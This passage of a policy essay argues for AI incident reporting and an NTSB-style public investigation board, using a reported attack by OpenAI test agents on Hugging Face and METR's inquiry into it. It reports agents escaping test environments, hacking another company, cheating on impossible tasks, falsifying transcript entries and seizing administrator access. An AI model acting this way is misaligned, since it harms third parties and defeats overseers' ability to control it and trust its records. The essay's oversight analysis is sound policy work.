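SAFE's members would run it, and governments would take part only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina objects that the plan includes no public body like NASA, and fears that companies close to the largest AI markets will decide what counts as an incident. He compares the plan with the management of internet addresses, where a system built by industry took about 20 years to gain international legitimacy.

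The Linux Foundation promises that no single company or part of the industry will control SAFE's findings. *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) raises the problem that a single company had largely directed the alliance. The alliance's move to the foundation in September should help with this.

INPO is the strongest evidence in SAFE's favour. The nuclear industry runs it, yet every American nuclear plant operator belongs, and it has lasted more than 45 years. But a strict regulator backs it, and a company that left would have to explain why to that regulator. Nuclear operators also have less to fear than AI developers from sharing technical details, since they rarely compete on reactor design. An AI developer might be describing its newest agent to a group that includes its rivals and suppliers.

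Removing names will not solve this problem, because only a handful of companies could have built the agents that attacked Hugging Face, while NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands. SAFE's own staff should receive the reports, and members should see only the general lessons. A public body such as NIST would be better still, if Congress required it to keep the reports confidential.

Accascina proposes that reports stay confidential and lessons become public by default, with narrow, documented and temporary exceptions. The company that failed could correct errors but would not decide alone what was safe to publish. This is a better rule than the one in SAFE's draft, which is to publish "when appropriate", because small companies that never join can make the same mistakes and need the lessons too.

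### Failures that nobody outside can see

An AI company may be the only one that knows its agent broke out of a test environment, whereas a pilot who strays into the wrong airspace knows that a controller may be watching.

This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Aviation workers report mechanics' mistakes and misread checklists even though air traffic controllers cannot see them. Outsiders can also see some AI failures, as when Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems. GovAI wants better ways to trace an agent to the company running it, which would help victims find out who attacked them.

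Suppose a failure would cost a developer $20 million in lost sales and lawsuits if the public learned of it. Reporting it publicly guarantees this loss. Reporting it confidentially costs $1 million in staff time and legal fees, and the failure may still become public another way. The following table shows how large the fine for concealment must be before reporting is cheaper, on average, than hiding the failure.

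| | 10% chance that a hidden failure comes out | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Public report | More than $180 million | More than $20 million |
| Confidential report | More than $10 million | More than $2 million |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why confidentiality, protection for staff and penalties for concealment work best together. Confidentiality reduces what a company loses by reporting, and protecting employees who speak up makes hiding an incident riskier. Even with both measures, the $1 million maximum for a first violation in California or New York would be too small in this example. Fines should therefore depend on a company's revenue, as they do in the EU, and should be much higher for hiding an incident than for reporting it late.

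Companies sometimes disclose failures without such pressure. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and revealed six more incidents. But it did so two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when the whole industry was under scrutiny, and it could decide what its framework covered.

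Immunity and fines will not help if the company has not noticed the failure. The reader who commented on Accascina's article described an agent called ROME, from the Chinese company Alibaba, that escaped during training. A firewall caught it, and the team at first thought it was an ordinary security incident. They realised that their own agent was responsible only after matching the times of the firewall's alerts with the training records. Anthropic likewise found its models' break-ins only by searching old transcripts.

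A law that requires companies to report only the incidents they have discovered gives them a reason not to look for any. New York partly deals with this by starting the reporting period when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, but a developer that never reads its logs may not know even that much. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must keep. It should also require developers to search the data regularly for agents that have left their test environments or used passwords nobody gave them, and to report how much they searched as well as what they found.

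## Independent investigation of AI accidents

The people who report a failure often know only part of what caused it, so after a serious accident someone has to collect evidence from everyone involved and work out what happened. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this.

### How the NTSB works

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, filled a gap where some airlines have an emergency exit, and a schoolteacher found it in his back garden.

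The law puts the NTSB in charge of investigating civil aircraft accidents, so it did not need an invitation from Boeing or the airline. It also did not answer to the FAA, which had approved the aircraft and oversaw the factory. In 1975, Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The president nominates its five board members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

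NTSB investigators can subpoena documents and testimony, inspect factories and test parts. Airlines must preserve the wreckage and records until the investigators take custody of them.

The NTSB has only about 400 staff, so it relies on the companies that know the aircraft. The FAA always takes part in an aviation investigation, and the NTSB can invite the manufacturer, the airline and the unions as "parties". The parties send technical staff, not lawyers or insurers, to work under the NTSB's direction. The parties help to establish the facts and may propose conclusions, but the NTSB does the analysis without them.

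Boeing engineers who help with an NTSB investigation may find evidence that someone will use to sue Boeing. The NTSB accepts this conflict of interest because it needs their knowledge, but it keeps control of the investigation. When Boeing discussed the door plug inquiry with journalists in June 2024, the NTSB cut off the company's access to investigative information and barred it from asking questions at the public hearing.

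Airliners carry two recorders. One stores at least 25 hours of measurements such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls, and the other records sound in the cockpit. On this aircraft the voice recorder kept only two hours, and it recorded over the accident before anyone switched it off. Boeing also had no record of removing the plug at the factory. Investigators worked out what had happened from the recovered plug, which lacked the damage its four bolts would have caused if they had been in place, and from a photograph taken at the factory, which showed that bolts were missing.

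In June 2025 the board voted on the *probable cause*, its formal finding about why an accident happened. It found that Boeing had not given its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and it named the FAA's weak oversight of Boeing as a contributing factor. The FAA might have been slower to reach that second conclusion if it had run the inquiry itself.

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. The FAA must reply to a recommendation within 90 days but can refuse it. By the NTSB's count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. Because the NTSB doesn't write the rules, it never has to investigate a failure of its own rules, but good recommendations can go unheeded for years.

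No part of the board's report may serve as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Passengers can still use the facts investigators collected, such as the missing bolts, but they cannot show a jury the board's conclusion about the cause. The rule is meant to stop companies from treating the investigation as the start of a trial. It works imperfectly because lawyers can read the report and look for the same evidence themselves.

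### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability cooperated, without permission, in an attack on Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI announced it would review the incident itself, with external advisers and oversight from its own safety committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It also agreed to let METR examine how the agents behaved.

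Two reports on the attack came out on 26 August. OpenAI's is 37 pages long and covers the events before, during and after the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is 91 pages long but covers much less of the story. It describes in detail how the investigators worked. Two of them were on METR's staff, and the third was from Redwood Research, under contract to METR.

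They spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two days at the end of July, but they pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill those gaps.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the break-in, which could easily leave out agents that declined to take part. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and wider search, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

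They then checked whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that they had transcripts for the agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing. This was a good check because it did not depend on OpenAI's assurance that it had handed over everything relevant.

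OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from its last week. The agreement also limited the inquiry to seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. It excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

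At OpenAI's request, one of the seven questions was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators found that it had. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the required way, and an agent with an impossible task has a strong reason to look for a way to cheat. Other developers can act on this finding. It is also probably less embarrassing for OpenAI than a fault in its training or monitoring would be.

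METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the investigators' private report, and removed some details of how the main model was trained. The investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

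They delegated most of the analysis to AI because they could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. Many were millions of tokens long. A transcript of one million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, all 1,300 would take one person more than 30 working years.

The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. After one failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively, a second suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

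The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model lied to them, but acknowledge that they might not have detected a lie.

### How the inquiry compares with an NTSB investigation

| Feature | NTSB | Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The NTSB, under a legal duty | OpenAI, by agreement with METR |
| Scope | The NTSB decides, and can examine the regulator too. | OpenAI chose the dates, and the agreement set seven questions. |
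| Evidence | Subpoenas, inspections and a duty to preserve records | Whatever OpenAI agreed to supply. It supplied more on request. |
| The machine that failed | Investigators take custody of the wreckage and test it. | No access to the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| The company's role | Helps to find facts under NTSB direction, with no part in the analysis | Supplied data and interviews, commented on drafts and could redact them |
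| Time | Often one to two years, with a preliminary report after about a month | Six days on site, with publication four weeks after the agreement |
| Funding | Congress | No fee, but free credits from OpenAI |
| Result | A probable cause and recommendations | Preliminary answers to the seven questions |
| Use in a damages suit | The law excludes the board's report. | No special rule |

Critics of the inquiry argued that terms like these made real independence impossible. OpenAI decided what the investigators could ask, could delete what it did not want published, and could choose not to invite them back. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, pointed to the free credits and the use of a model from the same family as the attackers. Some critics also feared that OpenAI would get the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny. A few thought the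 investigators should have withdrawn publicly when they could not examine the most important events.

The investigators replied that it was very valuable to bring in outsiders early, while the company was still working out what had happened. OpenAI had given them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered their questions during a busy period and twice extended their access. The investigators called the exercise "an excellent precedent". They acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders had affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

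That last admission supports the critics. An NTSB investigator does not have to worry that harsh criticism will keep the agency from investigating the next crash. But withdrawing would have left the public with only OpenAI's account, and the investigators published their report's weaknesses in unusual detail. It is reasonable to trust their findings about the agents' behaviour that week, but not to treat them as a verdict on OpenAI. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so the company's account of what its managers knew and did remained unverified.

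### What evidence an AI investigator needs

The idea of a flight recorder for intelligent machines goes back to *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, a 2017 paper by the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka. They proposed that every robot carry a device that continuously records what the robot senses, decides and does. If a care robot knocked someone over, investigators could find out from the recording whether it had failed to see the person or had seen them and moved anyway.

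If an AI agent deletes a company's customer records, it may have misread its instructions, obeyed a hidden command in an email, or used a tool that deleted more than its description indicated. Each cause needs a different repair, even though the damage looks the same.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan's 2025 paper sorts the possible causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from the agent's situation, such as a malicious email. Cognitive errors are mistakes in the agent's processing, such as misunderstanding a request. An incident can involve all three. In the Hugging Face case, the impossible tasks were a contextual factor, and the agents also held a false belief about how OpenAI would score them. The system factors are much less clear, because the training was out of scope.

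To tell these causes apart, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have:

- activity logs, including the instructions, the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the outside material it read;
- documentation of the system and, where necessary, access to it;
- information about the tools it used, such as their versions, permissions and errors.

They recommend that developers and deployers keep this information and give it to investigators on request, even though some of it may be too private or commercially sensitive to publish.

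When many agents act at once, investigators also need exact times to work out which agent influenced which. OpenAI's transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. They tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

An AI agent's written reasoning is its closest equivalent to a cockpit voice recording. It can reveal a plan that the agent's actions alone would not, but it may omit factors that influenced the agent, much as pilots do not say everything they think. Investigators should use it to form hypotheses and then test them.

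Developers can easily store the transcripts of agents they run internally. A transcript of five million tokens takes up about 20 megabytes as plain text, so 1,300 of them would fit on a cheap memory stick. Customers' logs are harder to keep because they may contain medical notes, passwords and private conversations. A sensible compromise would be to delete logs on schedule but preserve the relevant ones as soon as anyone reports an accident. The EU AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. That is a useful minimum, but people may not discover that a lending system is biased until much later.

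The developer should also preserve the exact model, its instructions and its surrounding software, the equivalent of an aircraft's wreckage. After a serious incident, the Act requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering a high-risk system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack and barred its researchers from using it. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but investigators should be able to run such a model later in a sealed environment.

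### When the records may be false

In the Hugging Face inquiry, at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. They doubted that any agent had done something much more ambitious, because they would have expected to find cases in between as well.

This argument is plausible but not conclusive. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, but it says that by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the computers that stored the messages. The agents might therefore have been able to change the messages before they were copied. The investigators thought this unlikely, but they could not check because they had no transcripts from those days. The investigation's narrow scope therefore made it harder to test the evidence on the questions it did cover.

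Developers can make logs harder to change undetected by giving each entry a code computed from the previous entry, so that altering an old entry breaks the codes that follow it. But the codes only reveal changes made after an entry is recorded. If an agent gives the recorder false information, the log will preserve it. The recorder therefore has to be somewhere the agent cannot reach, and it should record what the computer did rather than what the agent reported.

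Investigators can also compare different organisations' records. Hugging Face's analysis counted about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An investigator with both Hugging Face's records and the transcripts could try to match each action to a transcript. An action with no match would mean that a transcript was missing, incomplete or false. The investigators made a similar comparison on a small scale when they found that their transcripts matched Hugging Face's account of when it shut the agents out.

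A company might alter records too. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no evidence to the contrary. But misleading METR would mainly harm a company's reputation, whereas knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency like the NTSB can be a crime.

If doubts about some records remain, the report should identify which conclusions depend on them. Hugging Face's records are enough to show that the attack happened. A finding that no agent deleted evidence of its actions depends heavily on the agents' own logs, so it deserves less confidence.

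AI analysts need checking as well. Investigators could mix in 50 transcripts with known contents and count how many problems the AI misses. They could also repeat the analysis with a model from another family. Sending OpenAI's secrets to a rival's servers would be hard to arrange, but an open-weight model could run on OpenAI's own machines.

People should still read some transcripts in full. If they read 60 chosen at random and found no serious problem that the AI had missed, the rule of three would put the share of transcripts with such problems below about 5%. At 50 hours per transcript, this would take 20 people about a month. A public agency could manage that, although three people with six days could not.

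### When nobody can repeat the failure

An AI model chooses its words partly at random, so it may not repeat a failure when investigators give it the same task again. The websites it used may have changed, and other agents that influenced it may no longer be running. By the rule of three, investigators would need about 3,000 attempts to be fairly sure of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs.

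Aviation has also had failures that were hard to explain. In 1991 a Boeing 737 rolled over and crashed near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people aboard, and the NTSB could not determine why. Another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132. In 1996 a crew had a similar problem but landed safely and could describe it. Engineers later found that a valve controlling the rudder could jam under extreme conditions and move the rudder the wrong way. In 1999 the NTSB concluded that this had most likely caused the Pittsburgh crash, and in 2001 it revised its finding on the Colorado Springs crash to the same probable cause.

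The investigators showed that the valve could jam, that a jam fitted the recorded movements of the aircraft, and that other explanations fitted less well, but they never proved that it had jammed on either flight. They also kept the first case open to revision. AI investigators should do the same, which means keeping evidence for years and looking for similar incidents at other companies.

Investigators can copy software and restart it from just before the failure, which they cannot do with an aircraft. Suppose an agent stole a password after finding that its task was impossible. Investigators could restart it 1,000 times from that point, and another 1,000 times with a task it could solve. If it stole the password 40 times in the first set and twice in the second, the impossible task was very probably a contributing cause. If the rates were the same, they would have to look for another cause.

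Such experiments require access to the model, which the Hugging Face investigators lacked. Even with access, they would be less informative for hundreds of agents that influence one another, since a small change in one agent's message could alter everything that follows. A model might also recognise that it was in a reconstruction and behave better. When the results are unclear, investigators should report that the cause is unknown and recommend precautions against each likely cause.

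### METR's call for root-cause inquiries

Before it began work at OpenAI, METR had set out what a fuller investigation would involve. The Decoder reports that it wanted AI companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it closely. The researchers would determine what happened, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fixes addressed the cause.

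METR wants investigators of AI accidents to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour under investigation disappears. Retraining a frontier model from scratch for one investigation would be prohibitively expensive, but a developer could repeat a late stage of training or run the experiment on a smaller model.

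At OpenAI, the investigators got the transcripts and the interviews, but not the model or the training data. Their report therefore resembles the NTSB's preliminary reports, which give the known facts and leave the cause for later. METR expected that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and saw narrower early inquiries as a way to establish basic facts sooner. This is a good plan if the full inquiry follows. Otherwise, a company could let outsiders establish the least disputed facts and withhold the rest.

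### A public investigation board

METR's plan still depends on companies agreeing to it. In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued in *The Guardian* that the government should not need companies' permission to investigate. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their complaint that no government agency had "both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the attack. They proposed a federal body, modelled on the NTSB, that could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in experts such as METR.

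Members of Congress were already questioning OpenAI. The Office of Rep. Casar's *Oversight letter to OpenAI* complained that the company had not released the relevant logs and called for hearings and a full investigation into its culpability. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened his own inquiry and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. CyberScoop reported that he also accused the company of omitting important details from its technical report.

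Congress can issue subpoenas, and public pressure may bring out facts that a request would not. But congressional inquiries are partly about blame, so OpenAI's lawyers will want its staff to reveal as little as possible. The committees also have few people who could analyse 1,300 transcripts. The European Commission is better placed, since it can demand documents and access to a model, but it enforces the AI Act and would have to judge whether its own supervision had failed. The NTSB is separate from the FAA to avoid this problem.

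In November, lawmakers from both parties proposed a review board for cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The US government set up a similar board in 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in which officials and industry experts studied major hacks. In 2024 it published a severe report on security failures at Microsoft. But it had no subpoena power, and several of its members worked for technology companies. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American telephone companies. An AI board would therefore need its powers, full-time staff and members' terms written into law.

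Developers could object that a board would expose their secrets, especially if it copied the NTSB's practice of inviting several companies to take part in an investigation. Arnold and Llerena propose legal protection for some confidential information. The board could also let only the developer, the victim and any company whose product was involved take part. Rival AI developers need only the lessons from an accident, unlike an airliner's few large suppliers, which all need to understand a crash.

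Developers may also worry about facing several investigations at once. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, and several state attorneys general were interested in it. Arnold and Llerena suggest giving one agency priority, opening investigations only when clear triggers are met, and limiting each investigation to the incident. That last limit could leave the board with much the same scope as METR if the company defined the incident. An AI board should be free to trace an attack back to the model's training, just as the NTSB could trace the door plug failure back to the factory and then to the FAA.

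Another objection is that compulsory investigations would end the voluntary cooperation that METR's investigators valued. Companies might call their lawyers first and write less down. The risk is real, but aviation companies cooperate with the NTSB even though it can compel them, partly because they want a say in establishing the facts. A rule keeping the board's conclusions out of damages suits would encourage cooperation, and victims could still use the underlying evidence. Voluntary inquiries could continue for the many incidents too small for the board.

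A more serious difficulty is that investigations are slow. The door plug investigation took almost 18 months, and an AI company may replace its model several times in that period. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after the attack. But the NTSB does not always wait for its final report to make recommendations. Six weeks after the 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport, it urgently recommended banning helicopters from part of a route whenever certain runways were in use, and the FAA acted within days. An AI board could likewise publish the basic facts within a month and warn other developers as soon as it found a danger they might share.

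There may also be too few experts without ties to a developer, as private assessors have already found. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the board could start with a small permanent staff and hire outside specialists for each case. The government would pay the specialists and the board would decide what they could publish, so an assessor like METR would not need a developer's goodwill to do its work.

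The board would need a trigger for investigations that does not depend on a company's judgement of catastrophic risk. It could investigate whenever an agent breaks into someone else's computers, a thief takes a frontier model's weights, or there are serious questions about an AI system's part in a death. It should be free to decline routine cases and to investigate near misses that look important. Victims should also be able to call in the board, because a company may be slow to learn that its own system is responsible. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until at least a week after they began to misbehave, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.
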